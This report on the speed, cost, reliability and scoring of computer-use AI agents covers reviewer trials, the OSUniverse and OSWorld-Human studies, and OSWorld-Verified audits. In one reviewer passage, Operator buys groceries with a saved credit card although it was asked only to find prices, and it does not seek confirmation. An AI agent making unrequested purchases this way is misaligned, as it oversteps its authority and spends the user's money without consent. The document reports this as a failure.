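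Newton, whose partner works at Anthropic, concluded that Operator was slower, more frustrating and more expensive than doing the tasks by hand. Newton can check an Uber price on a phone in about 10 seconds. Part of the delay had little to do with the model, because Operator used its own browser, where Newton was not logged in to anything and no site had a saved address. Newton also reports that another tester, Dan Shipper, found that many websites blocked the agent.

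Fowler got Operator to book a restaurant, make a meme and change a Facebook privacy setting. It got a date wrong on a calendar and failed to negotiate with a customer service agent. When searching for an internet plan, it reported a price of $13 a month when the page showed a saving of $13. Once Fowler asked for the full price, it gave the right total and said that the price would rise after an introductory period.

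A more serious failure followed when Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Fowler had logged it in to grocery services with saved credit cards. While Fowler was away from the computer, Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, which came to about $31 with delivery, fees and a tip. It had found eggs for $5.99 on another site, though with a minimum order of $20. Fowler had not asked it to buy anything, and it did not request confirmation. OpenAI admitted that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

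Other reviewers had similarly mixed results. In a trial by Bloomberg's Rachel Metz, summarised by Futurism, Operator ordered ice cream with some guidance but often got details wrong in a schedule spreadsheet. A reviewer for AARP, the US organisation for older people, had a better experience with groceries. Operator reported that the ice cream was out of stock and asked whether a substitute for one brand of hot dogs was acceptable.

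Lee gave different agents the same shopping task. In June 2025, Operator misread "Bananas (5)" as 15 bananas, left out one item and added several that were not on the list. Even after Lee corrected the list, it put only 13 of the 16 items in the cart, and Anthropic's agent did worse. A month later, ChatGPT agent missed only the onions, but it then got stuck because a security check blocked the shop's login page, which was on the parent company's website. Lee considered the new agent far better at shopping but still too unreliable to trust.

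These are all single trials of tasks the reviewers chose. They show what could go wrong and how much help the agents might need, but not how often an average user would succeed.

### OSUniverse: 160 tasks with times and costs

*OSUniverse* (Davydova, Jeffries et al., 2025) provided more systematic figures. Its 160 desktop tasks span five levels of difficulty, with step budgets from 5 to 100. The easiest tasks only require reading the screen, while the hardest include drawing with the mouse and playing games that require quick reactions. A hard task counts up to 16 times as much as an easy one in the total score. A Gemini model judges the results, and its verdicts differed from human reviewers' on fewer than 2% of tasks on average.

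The study tested a March 2025 version of OpenAI's model and the Claude model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The numbers of tasks passed in the table are calculated from the published results for each level, and the averages are the totals divided by 160 or by the number of passes.

| | OpenAI's agent | Anthropic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 47.80% | 28.36% |
| Tasks passed | 109 (68%) | 70 (44%) |
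| Total run time | 55,921 seconds | 26,611 seconds |
| Time per task | 350 seconds | 166 seconds |
| Time per task passed | 513 seconds | 380 seconds |
| Total cost | $124 | $73 |
| Cost per task | $0.78 | $0.46 |

OpenAI's agent was more accurate, but it took nearly six minutes per task on average, more than twice as long as Anthropic's. The difference is smaller per successful task, because Anthropic's agent spent more of its time on failed runs. Even this comparison puts OpenAI's agent at a disadvantage, because it passed more of the hard tasks.

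Davydova and colleagues call OpenAI's model the slowest and most expensive, and attribute this to its reasoning. Planning also took up the largest share of task time for the two open-source agents in *OSWorld-Human*. But in Davydova and colleagues' own results, an agent based on Alibaba's Qwen model was slower than OpenAI's, taking 96,500 seconds in total, or about ten minutes per task. It scored 18.64%.

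The figures come from each agent's best run. OpenAI's agent scored 45.1% and 43.1% in two other runs. The averages also include failed attempts, some of which continued until the agent ran out of steps. The study describes all the tasks as simple for an average office worker, but it did not time people on them. It therefore shows that the agents needed minutes per task, but not how much slower they were than a person.

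### When delegating saves the user time

Apart from the time the agent spends on a task, the user spends time writing the instruction, checking the result and dealing with any failure. A simple calculation shows how accurate an agent must be before delegating to it saves the user time.

Let h be the time the user would need to do the task by hand, s the time to instruct the agent, v the time to check the result and c the time to clean up after a failure. The agent succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the user does the task by hand. The user then spends, on average:

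s + v + (1 − p)(c + h)

Delegating saves time only if this is less than h, which means:

p > (s + v + c) / (h + c)

Suppose a task takes two minutes by hand, close to the median of 112 seconds for people on OSWorld. If instructing the agent and checking its work take 20 seconds each, and a failure takes 30 seconds to clean up before the user does the task by hand, the agent must succeed more than 70/150, or 47%, of the time to save time. With OpenAI's 38.1% on OSWorld as a rough estimate of the success rate, the user would spend 133 seconds on average, slightly more than the 120 needed by hand. With Claude's 22%, the average would be 157 seconds, and with a 90% success rate it would be 55.

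The calculation so far leaves out the agent's speed because the user was free to do something else during the run. If the user must also watch a five-minute run, delegating takes at least 340 seconds even with an agent that never fails, so it cannot save time on a two-minute task. With these numbers, even a perfect agent would save time only if the user had to watch for less than 80 seconds. Watch mode therefore prevented Operator from saving users time on many short email tasks, however accurate it was.

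Some short tasks are not worth delegating even if the agent needs no supervision. Newton checked the Uber price by hand in 10 seconds, and typing the request and reading the answer could easily take longer.

Serious errors also raise the required accuracy. If cleaning up after a failure takes ten minutes on average instead of 30 seconds, the agent in the two-minute example must succeed 89% of the time. Some errors, such as sending an email to the wrong person, cause harm that can't be fully undone.

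Longer tasks are more favourable in principle. Suppose a task takes 20 minutes by hand, one minute to explain to the agent, two to check and two to clean up if the agent fails. The agent needs to succeed only 23% of the time to break even. However, agents succeed less often on long tasks, and a person can check 20 minutes of work in two only if the result is easy to inspect.

### Slow agents in the background

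The usual reply to complaints about speed is that a slow agent can work while its user does something else. OpenAI let users run several Operator tasks at once, such as ordering a mug while booking a campsite. The walking tour task in Newton's test suited this, since Newton could have left the browser tab and returned to a finished list.

An Android Authority reviewer asked ChatGPT agent to look for used cars on Facebook Marketplace and judged that a person could go through the listings faster. But the agent kept working while the reviewer left for about ten minutes to get coffee. It went through more than a hundred listings and produced a report on two to three dozen cars that met the criteria.

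This kind of use suits research across many pages, product comparisons and repeated software tests. Such tasks take a person a long time, have no urgent deadline and need little more than one instruction. The user can spot-check the result, and an error does no lasting harm if nobody acts on it. Replit, for example, was using Claude to develop a feature that evaluates applications as they are being built.

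Purchases and email are much less suited to running in the background. An agent that stops for a login or a confirmation has to wait for the user, so someone who leaves for an hour may return to find that it stopped after 30 seconds. Without confirmations, the agent could continue, but the user would lose the chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect. Fowler's egg task started as a search for the lowest price, which was suitable for background use. It became a purchase only because the agent had access to a saved credit card and did not stop to ask.

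## OSWorld-Human (2025): where the minutes went

The OSUniverse study and reviewers of Operator timed whole runs, which shows that an agent is slow but not why. In June 2025, Reyna Abhyankar, Qi Qi and Yiying Zhang published *OSWorld-Human*, the first study of where agents spend their time on OSWorld tasks. They timed each model call, click and screenshot in runs by open-source agents. They also wrote out a short sequence of steps for each of the 369 tasks, so anyone can compare an agent's step count with the number the task requires.

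The original version timed one agent, Agent S2, on 37 tasks. An expanded version for the MLSys 2026 conference added a second agent, GTA1, and used 39 tasks, about a tenth of the benchmark.

### What S2 and GTA1 do in each step

S2 combines a large general model with smaller, specialised tools. Before the first step, the large model looks up notes on similar tasks, and sometimes information from the web, and uses them to draft a plan. Each step then has five parts:

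1. The harness takes a screenshot.
2. The large model receives the screenshot and a record of the run so far, and describes the next action in words (planning).
3. A smaller model converts that description into a position on the screen (grounding).
4. The harness performs the action.
5. The large model examines the new screenshot and judges whether the action worked (reflection).

*Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plans a list of subgoals and revises the remaining ones after each subgoal, even if nothing has gone wrong. On 65 OSWorld tasks with a 50-step limit, this raised success by 6.15 percentage points, or four tasks, compared with replanning only after a failure. S2 also has two tools for targets that are hard to click. One uses text recognition to find the first and last words of a passage, and the other writes values directly into spreadsheet cells,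 including a whole column at once.

GTA1 has no retrieval or reflection. Its planner proposes several actions at once, a judge model chooses one, and a grounding model locates where on the screen to perform it. In *GTA1*, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose this design because some actions on a real desktop are irreversible, so an agent cannot try out a series of them in advance. With a limit of 50 steps, eight proposals per step raised GTA1's success rate on OSWorld from 41.3% to 43.4%. Doubling the limit to 100 steps produced the same gain, and both changes together raised the rate to 45.2%.

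Yang and colleagues also expect parallel proposals to save time. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model from ByteDance, did better with 15 steps and 32 proposals per step than with 100 steps and one proposal per step. The saving comes entirely from taking fewer steps. For the same number of steps, parallel proposals make the agent slower, because it has to wait for the slowest proposal and then for the judge.

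In the timing study, S2 used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for all its large-model calls and had a limit of 50 steps. GTA1 used OpenAI's o3, with four parallel planning calls per step and a limit of 100 steps. It tried each planning call up to three times if the reply contained no valid action, so one step could involve as many as 12 planning calls.

### Forty minutes for one user account

One of the 39 tasks was to create a user account for remote login, with a given name and password and access to a single folder. S2 succeeded on its fiftieth and last permitted step, after more than 40 minutes, or roughly 50 seconds per step. GTA1 succeeded in 54 steps but took almost twice as long, or roughly 90 seconds per step.

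An agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, longer than most tasks take. In their conference talk on *OSWorld-Human*, the researchers gave 20 to 30 seconds as a typical time per step. At that rate, the agent would have taken 24 to 36 steps, several times the 7.5 actions that LibreOffice Writer tasks require on average.

The table shows how the two agents' time divides among the parts of a step, averaged over the sampled tasks.

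| Part of the run | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflection | 33.6% | – |
| Judging | – | 22.5% |
| Grounding | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Retrieval | 3.1% | – |
| Screenshots | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Mouse and keyboard actions | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Calls to the large model account for 90% of S2's time and 97% of GTA1's, so faster screenshots or mouse actions would save little time. Grounding is quick because the small model receives a single screenshot and returns about 12 tokens.

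S2 took too many steps as well as too long over each one, so faster planning alone would not have been enough either. Based on its shares of time, S2 would spend about six and a half minutes of a 12-minute run on planning, four minutes on reflection and 24 seconds on screenshots and actions. If planning and reflection took no time, the run would still last about a minute and a half, three times as long as Abhyankar and colleagues estimate for a person.

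These shares of time come from particular models and servers in 2025, and a different model would change them. Abhyankar and colleagues expect their findings to apply to single-model agents too, because these also repeatedly observe the screen, call a large model and act. That is reasonable for the finding that model calls take most of the time, but less so for the exact split between planning and checking, because a single-model agent makes no separate reflection or judging calls.

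### Why later steps take longer

Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the model processes the whole record of the run again at every step, and the prompt keeps growing as that record gets longer.

Suppose the prompt at step k has a + bk tokens, where a is the fixed part, such as the instructions, and b is what each step adds. The total that the model reads is then:

tokens read in N steps = aN + bN(N + 1)/2

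With a = 5,000 and b = 300, the model reads 66,500 tokens in a run of 10 steps and 632,500 in a run of 50, which is 9.5 times as many tokens for five times as many steps. In a run of 100 steps, it would read about two million tokens, 30 times as many as in the run of 10. A wasted step therefore adds more than its own time to the run, because it also lengthens the prompt for every later step.

Most of this reading is repetition, which a technique called prompt caching, or prefix caching, can avoid. The server keeps the results of its earlier computation, and when a new prompt starts with the same tokens as the last one, it processes only the new part. With perfect caching, the 50-step run in the example would process 5,000 + 50 × 300 = 20,000 tokens instead of 632,500. The agents in the study seem to have benefited little from caching, since the researchers said in their talk that the median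 prompt had 10,000 to 15,000 uncached tokens.

Another remedy is to keep only the most recent steps in the record. The software package for the Agent S family, *gui agents*, keeps eight screenshots by default, according to its documentation. If the agent in the example dropped everything older than eight steps, it would read about 362,000 tokens in 50 steps, 43% fewer than before. But the two remedies interfere with each other, because dropping the oldest screenshot changes the prompt near its beginning, and the server can no longer reuse its work on what comes after.

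Caching shortens only the time a model spends reading the prompt. Abhyankar and colleagues attribute most of the time for planning, reflection and judging to this reading, but their token counts for GTA1 cast some doubt on that. GTA1's planning calls read 87 million tokens and generated 10 million, about one for every 8.5 read. At that ratio, a call with a 12,000-token prompt would generate around 1,400 tokens, which takes 28 seconds at a plausible speed of 50 tokens per second. For a reasoning model such as o3, generating the output may well have taken longer than reading the prompt.

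The researchers expect generation to become the bottleneck once caching is common and models reason for longer. They suggest speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

The accessibility tree makes prompts even longer. Abhyankar and colleagues tested its effect on S2 with one task per application. They cut each tree off at 10,000 tokens, but that could still double the length of a typical prompt. Building a tree took up to 26 seconds. At that speed, an agent would spend almost 22 minutes of a 50-step run waiting for trees.

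The accessibility tree could still save time if it cut enough steps. On the GIMP task, it reduced the number of steps from 49 to 17. On the Calc task, the number rose from 14 to the limit of 50, but fell to 10 when the screenshot also had numbered marks. Because there was only one task per application, these differences may reflect the chosen tasks more than the applications.

### Clicking the wrong place for 27 minutes

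Some of the excess steps came from poor grounding. In 23% of GTA1's failures, the planner chose the right action, but the grounding model returned the wrong position and the agent kept retrying. That is only four or five tasks if GTA1 failed about half of the 39, as its overall success rate suggests.

One of these tasks was to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. The planner's instruction to click the list of search engines in the settings was correct, but the grounding model kept returning positions around the tab bar. The planner's output noted several times that the screen still showed the same engines, and the planner dropped this approach after 18 steps. This loop lasted 27 minutes and cost $8.47. In total, the agent wasted 72 steps in ten loops and failed when it reached its limit of 100 steps.

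Abhyankar and colleagues then searched for loops in all failed runs of more than 50 steps. They counted consecutive steps as a loop if the steps were alike in at least two of four respects: the wording of the plan, the wording of the action, the position of the click (within 50 pixels) and the screenshot. By this test, the agent spent 66% of its steps in loops. It recovered from 54% of the loops, abandoned its approach in 37% and ran out of steps in 9%.

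The test probably also flags some useful steps, such as scrolling through a long list, where the agent keeps the mouse in one place and describes the same action each time. It also can't distinguish a grounding model that misses its target from a planner that keeps choosing a bad action, although the researchers attribute the loops to grounding errors.

Grounding took up only 2% of GTA1's time, but its mistakes caused loops that added many planning and judging calls. When the researchers adjusted for steps that grounding failures caused, grounding's share rose to 12% and planning's fell from 75% to 67%.

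Even so, clicking was no longer the main weakness it had been in OSWorld's first tests in 2024. Agashe and colleagues sorted S2's failures by cause and found that bad plans had become the most common.

The repeated reading also raises the cost. *OSWorld-Human* reports an average of $2.43 per task for GTA1, but this does not match its table of token counts and prices, which adds up to about $307 for the 39 tasks, or $7.87 each, with planning accounting for 84% of the total. Both per-task figures are well above the $0.78 that OpenAI's agent cost per task on OSUniverse, though the tasks were different.

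### A short route through every task

To count the unnecessary steps, the researchers needed to know how many steps each task requires. Two computer science graduate students wrote a reference route for each of the 369 tasks. Most OSWorld tasks name a source for the solution, such as a forum answer, which the students translated into mouse and keyboard actions. For the other tasks, they worked out a route themselves. They checked each other's work and ran every route in OSWorld's virtual machine to make sure it passed.

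The students allowed keyboard shortcuts, which ordinary users often know. Outside the operating-system tasks, they allowed scripts and other programming only if the source used them. Epoch AI used these routes to estimate that about 12% of the tasks take more than 20 actions.

Each route has two versions. The single-action version counts every click, text entry and keyboard command as a separate step. The grouped version combines all the actions a person could carry out correctly from the same view of the screen into one step. For example, clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column with it are three actions, but they form one group because everything they involve is visible from the start.

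| Application | Single actions | Groups | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc | 13.2 | 4.5 | 66% |
| LibreOffice Impress | 7.8 | 4.0 | 49% |
| LibreOffice Writer | 7.5 | 3.2 | 57% |
| Thunderbird | 6.7 | 3.8 | 43% |
| Chrome | 5.8 | 4.3 | 26% |
| VLC | 5.1 | 3.7 | 27% |
| Operating system | 3.9 | 2.0 | 49% |
| VS Code | 3.6 | 2.0 | 44% |
| GIMP | 2.8 | 2.0 | 29% |

Grouping helps most in spreadsheets, where the user stays on one sheet, and least in Chrome, where many clicks open a new page. These reductions are an upper limit on how many model calls batching could save on these routes. Aggarwal and colleagues later measured how much time batching saves in practice.

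### The Weighted Efficiency Score

Abhyankar and colleagues combine success and step counts in a Weighted Efficiency Score. A failed task earns nothing. A successful one earns the number of steps in the reference route divided by the number the agent took, so a task with a six-step route earns 0.5 if the agent took 12. The average over all n tasks is:

WES⁺ = (1/n) × sum of (reference steps / agent's steps) over the successful tasks

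The published version then multiplies this average by a penalty for slow failures. If F is the average number of steps in failed runs and S is the agent's step limit:

WES = WES⁺ × (1 − F/S)

For illustration, take an agent with a limit of 50 steps and four tasks:

| Task | Reference steps | Agent's steps | Result | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | Passed | 0.50 |
| B | 4 | 16 | Passed | 0.25 |
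| C | 5 | 50 | Failed | 0 |
| D | 8 | 10 | Failed | 0 |

The success rate is 50%, and WES⁺ is 0.75/4, or about 19%. The failed runs took 30 steps on average, so the penalty factor is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4, and the final score is 7.5%. If the routes for A and B consist of three and two groups, the grouped version halves both scores.

The researchers applied the score to 16 agents whose runs were public. An earlier version of *OSWorld-Human*, submitted for review, reported WES⁺ without the penalty. The table gives both scores for five of the agents, with success rates from the earlier version. UI-TARS-72B-DPO is another ByteDance model.

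| Agent (step limit) | Success rate | WES⁺ single | WES⁺ grouped | WES single | WES grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 (50) | 41.4% | 28.2% | 17.4% | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 (100) | 42.5% | 23.7% | 14.3% | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 (50) | 34.5% | 20.0% | 11.4% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO (50) | 24.6% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4 with accessibility tree (15) | 12.2% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |

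S2 with Gemini 2.5 had the highest efficiency scores. Its success rate of 41.4% falls to 28.2% when scored for efficiency against the single-action routes, and to 17.4% against the grouped ones. The introduction to the paper's earlier version pairs the 17.4% with UI-TARS-1.5's success rate of 42.5%. The published introduction pairs 41.4% with 15.6%, both from S2.

More importantly, the earlier version concludes that the best agents take 1.5 to 2.4 times as many steps as necessary, while the published version puts this at 2.7 to 4.3 times. Both ranges come from dividing S2's success rate by its two efficiency scores. The published range is higher because its scores include the penalty for failed runs, not because the agents had become less efficient. The lower range therefore better describes how many steps a successful run took.

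Even the lower range is approximate, because it comes from an average of ratios. If two tasks each have a four-step route and the agent takes 4 steps on one and 16 on the other, it scores 1 and 0.25, an average of 0.625. Inverting that average gives 1.6 times as many steps as necessary, but the agent took 20 steps instead of 8, or 2.5 times as many.

*UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark for business software, counted steps directly and found a similar result. Overall, Gemini took 1.4 times as many steps as people, OpenAI's agent 1.6 times and Anthropic's 2.7 times.

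### A reward for giving up

The penalty for slow failures changes the ranking. UI-TARS-72B-DPO's completion rate was ten percentage points lower than that of S2 with Claude 3.7, but its final score was higher, at 11.0% against 6.6%. According to the failure scores in the earlier version, failed runs used about 64% of the step limit on average for S2 and about 21% for UI-TARS. A user waiting at the screen might well prefer an agent that fails quickly, but someone running it overnight would want the one that completes more tasks.

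Under this penalty, an agent that attempts nothing could outscore one that completes many tasks. An agent that answered FAIL to every task at the first step would pass OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks, or 8.1% of the benchmark. If the reference route for an impossible task is that single answer, the agent's final score with a 50-step limit would be 8.0%, which is higher than the score of S2 with Claude 3.7, which completed a third of the benchmark.

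The penalty also depends on the step limit, which each agent's developers choose. An agent whose failed runs last 20 steps gets a factor of 0.6 with a limit of 50 and 0.8 with a limit of 100, even though it behaves the same way. Abhyankar and colleagues think using each agent's own limit is fairest, because a higher limit usually leads to longer runs. That reasoning does not hold for an agent that stops long before reaching its limit.

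One entry in the published table also looks wrong. GPT-4o with screenshots and the accessibility tree has a final score of 8.5%, but the earlier version lists 6.7% before the penalty, which multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1 and so cannot raise it.

### Steps and seconds

Abhyankar and colleagues set out to explain why agents are slow, but their score uses the number of steps to approximate time instead of measuring it. Their own example shows how far off this can be. S2 and GTA1 took 50 and 54 steps to create the user account, so their scores would be nearly the same, but GTA1 took almost twice as long.

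Later benchmarks showed the same gap between step counts and time. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of an interface, found that agents with an accessibility tree or numbered marks typically needed no more steps than people did. But the fastest combination of model and input still took 3.7 times as long as a person, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long.

An agent can also take few steps but do a lot of reasoning. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), Kimi K3 averaged 42.2 steps per task but generated 125,000 tokens, about 3,000 per step. The benchmark lets a model issue several actions in one step, which may partly explain the high number of tokens per step.

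Agents compare worse with humans in seconds than in steps. *OSExpert* (2026) timed agents and human experts on complex tasks, and the agents took roughly 5 to 50 times as long. Depending on the group of tasks, OpenAI's agent averaged 240 to 361 seconds and the experts averaged 11 to 48. The agent completed almost none of the tasks, so its times come mostly from failed runs. *OSExpert* explains that agents typically make a new plan after every change on the screen and then carry out only one action, which fits the time shares for S2 and GTA1.

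### Routes written by people who knew the answer

The students who wrote the reference routes started from a published solution and looked for the shortest way to carry it out. An agent starts with only the instruction and has to find the right menu first. The people who set OSWorld's human baseline also had to search, because the software was new to them. This would have lowered their efficiency scores too, so a low score does not show that an agent explores more than a newcomer would.

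Some of the extra steps lead to success. Agashe and colleagues examined 29 tasks that S2 failed with 15 steps but completed with 50. The most common reasons were that the agent had enough steps to look for an element in several places or try another way of operating it. If such a run takes 40 steps on a task with a five-step route, it earns only 0.125, even though the agent would have failed with a 15-step limit.

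An agent can also take fewer steps than the reference route. The students typed spreadsheet entries by hand, while S2 can fill a column in one action. If it completes a 12-step task in three steps, it scores 4, as much as it would for eight successful tasks that each took twice as many steps as the reference. An older measure from navigation research, Success weighted by Path Length, avoids this by capping each task's score at 1.

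*Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, has no reference routes. Because nobody knows the shortest route, it divides the score on each task by the number of steps. A perfect run of 50 steps therefore scores a fifth as much as a perfect run of 10, even if neither wastes a step. Researchers can use this measure to compare agents on the same tasks, but not to tell how much the agents could still improve.

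The grouped routes require the most advance knowledge. The people who wrote them could confirm that three actions would work in succession because they had already seen the result. An agent that issues all three at once relies on a prediction, and a pop-up after the first click can send the other two to the wrong place. For this kind of reason, Anthropic advised developers in 2025 to have Claude take a screenshot and evaluate it after each step. On a task with a single group of three actions, an agent that follows this advice and makes no mistakes earns one third of the full grouped score.

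## OSWorld-Verified and the audits: how far a score can be trusted

The efficiency scores in *OSWorld-Human* depend on OSWorld's checking scripts as much as the success rate does, because a run that a script rejects scores zero. By mid-2025, companies and researchers using OSWorld had reported about 300 problems with its tasks and scripts. A team of about ten people at XLANG Lab spent roughly two months on repairs and released the result, OSWorld-Verified, on 28 July 2025.

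### Why tasks stopped working

Some tasks broke because websites changed. Speedtest.net removed the option to export results, which one task required. The car rental site Budget.com added a CAPTCHA, and other sites blocked the agents as suspected bots. Scripts that searched for a particular element in a page's code could fail after a redesign, even if the agent had reached the right page.

Other tasks depended on timing. In one, the user asks the agent to insert a screenshot at the cursor. The harness prepares this task by opening a document in LibreOffice Writer and pressing the down key eight times, which puts the cursor on the ninth line. If Writer was still loading, the cursor could end up in the wrong place before the agent started. Scores varied with the speed of the tester's computer, partly because of timing problems like this.

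Vague instructions also caused wrong verdicts. For example, a "purple background" can be light or dark purple, and an agent asked to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where it is unavailable could reasonably report either success or that the task is impossible.

Finally, some scripts rejected valid solutions. In the double-spacing task, selecting both paragraphs in one drag also changes the empty line between them, while formatting them one at a time does not. Both methods follow the instruction, but the original check did not accept both results. The benchmark also classed setting a custom background in VS Code as impossible, although an extension can do it, so an agent that found the extension failed.

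### What the repair changed

XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed the scripts and reworded instructions only where necessary, to keep scores comparable with earlier ones. But Epoch AI wrote in a later review that the update affected most of the instructions. Because these accounts conflict, it is safer to assume that many tasks changed in both wording and scoring.

For web tasks, many scripts now check a page's address instead of its code. The team replaced some heavily protected sites with similar ones and extended booking periods from four months to at least eight. Spreadsheet checks ignore harmless differences, such as a missing dollar sign. Some tasks have additional reference files, and an agent gets full marks for matching any of them. Document comparisons can now give a score between 0 and 1 instead of only a pass or a fail.

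The lab also standardised the runs. Until then, each team had run OSWorld on its own computers and had little reason to report faulty tasks. Some teams corrected only their own copy, and some changed tasks to get higher scores. OSWorld-Verified can run on up to 50 virtual machines in parallel on Amazon's cloud service, which shortens an evaluation from more than ten hours to minutes. For the verified leaderboard, developers submit their agent's code and the lab runs it, although institutions it trusts may send their own records instead. Anyone can still run the benchmark privately and publish the result.

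The repairs in OSWorld-Verified can raise an agent's score even if the agent hasn't improved. GTA1 scored 45.2% in its developers' tests on the original OSWorld and 53.1% when XLANG Lab ran it on OSWorld-Verified. The settings may also have differed, so the repairs may not explain the whole difference. The lab advises developers to compare OSWorld-Verified scores only with each other.

The benchmark has also kept changing under the same name. Epoch AI found that the lab altered another 10% of the instructions after July 2025, which is unusual for a benchmark used to track progress over time.

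The human baseline of 72% comes from the original tasks. Some people probably failed those tasks because of faulty scripts or instructions, so people would likely score higher on the repaired version. An agent that scores 80% on OSWorld-Verified may therefore be less than eight points ahead of people.

### What the tasks require

Epoch AI examined the tasks when the best agents were scoring almost 70%. One reviewer classified all 361 tasks, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample, so the percentages are rough. Some of the categories can also overlap.

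| Finding | Share of tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| A terminal is enough | 15% | 54 |
| Commands and scripts can replace much of the clicking | A further 30% | 108 |
| Serious errors make the task invalid | 10% | 36 |
| The task relies on live data from the internet | 10% | 36 |

Almost half of the tasks therefore need little or no use of the graphical interface. In some, the user explicitly asks for a command, such as one that force-closes a frozen program. Others can be done with or without the interface. For example, an agent can install a VS Code extension by clicking through menus or typing one line in the terminal.

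Spreadsheet tasks leave the most room for scripts. One task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in a range with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can find out which file is open and change it with a few lines of Python. Agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard. Some agents without such tools also used code. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, downloaded two Python packages to build a table of contact details.

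A higher OSWorld score may reflect better programming rather than better use of the screen. A user who only wants the blank cells filled has no reason to object to a script, but the score would then be a poor guide to how well an agent works in applications whose files a script cannot easily edit. Computer-use agents have the most to offer in those applications.

Interpreting the instruction can be harder than carrying it out. One task asks the agent to align the first text box on three slides to the right, the centre and the left. This could mean moving each box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes are grouped, so it is also unclear which is "the first". One reviewer thought the task had a reasonable best guess, which matched the reference file, but the other considered it fatally ambiguous. In general, reviewers who were more familiar with the conventions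 for the work involved, such as slides, images or code, were less likely to find the instructions fatally ambiguous.

People failed 28% of the tasks in the human baseline, and Epoch AI infers that ambiguity affects at most that share. That inference is too strong, because a person can guess correctly on an ambiguous task. The 28% is an upper limit only on the share of tasks that people failed because of ambiguity.

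The serious errors can make a task harder or easier to pass. A car rental task asks for cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but its script also requires a time of noon on both days, which the instruction never mentions. In a calculation task, the reference answer is 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27. By contrast, a user who finds a spreadsheet's cells too big asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit", and the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. Because some errors work in the agent's favor, errors in 10% of the tasks do not limit scores to 90%.

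### 150 failures, examined again

Epoch AI reviewed the tasks, while *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) audited the verdicts. The audit checked whether agents had really failed in 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The OSWorld runs came from OSWorld-Verified, so any wrong verdicts among them occurred despite the repairs.

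Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, judged all 150 runs from the screenshots, the actions and the agents' reasoning. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs without seeing the models' verdicts, including all 74 for which the models gave different verdicts or causes of failure. The final result for those 104 runs was the one the two groups agreed on, or a majority vote where they differed.

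| Benchmark | Runs | Valid work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

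Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. The script had rejected valid work in 10.7% of the runs, and the task was broken in 4.7%. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery data. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another.

The samples in the table are too small to show whether OSWorld's scripts are better or worse than WebArena's. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrong verdicts is 10.4% to 22.0% for all 150 runs. The same formula gives roughly 10% to 29% for the 57 OSWorld runs.

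The judges also disagreed with one another. On the 104 runs that everyone judged, Claude Sonnet considered 7.7% of the failure verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups considered 20.2% wrong. This set contained all the disputed runs, so agreement on ordinary runs is probably higher. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 cases in which valid work had been rejected, compared with 14 when it had them. Such mistakes are therefore harder to find when a developer publishes only a log of actions.

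The most common cause of the 122 genuine failures was repeating an action that had no effect (29.5%). One agent clicked "All results" 27 times although the page kept showing no results. Wrong clicks and other execution errors caused only 13.9% of the failures, whereas inaccurate clicks had appeared in more than 75% of the failed OSWorld runs in 2024. Some of the difference arises because the audit covers a different mix of benchmarks and counts only the earliest decisive error.

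### The passes nobody checked

Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit does not measure false passes, the runs that a script accepts although the agent did not do the job. To estimate how often an agent really succeeds, one needs both kinds of error. If s is the published score, f the share of passes that are false and r the share of failures in which the agent did valid work, then:

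true success rate = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)r

If an agent scores 80%, and 14% of its marked failures were actually successes, as the audit found for OSWorld (8 of 57), correcting those errors would raise its score by 2.8 percentage points. But if 3.5% of its passes were false, correcting them would lower the score by the same amount. So the audit cannot show whether a high score is too low or too high.

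The value of r also changes with the agent. Suppose that OSWorld's scripts reject valid work on 18 of the 361 tasks, whichever agent does them. If an agent completes those 18 tasks properly and is marked as failing 217 in total, 8% of its recorded failures are wrong verdicts. If it is marked as failing only 54, the share is a third. As agents improve, faulty tasks make up more of the remaining failures, and small differences between the best scores are weaker evidence of real differences between the agents.

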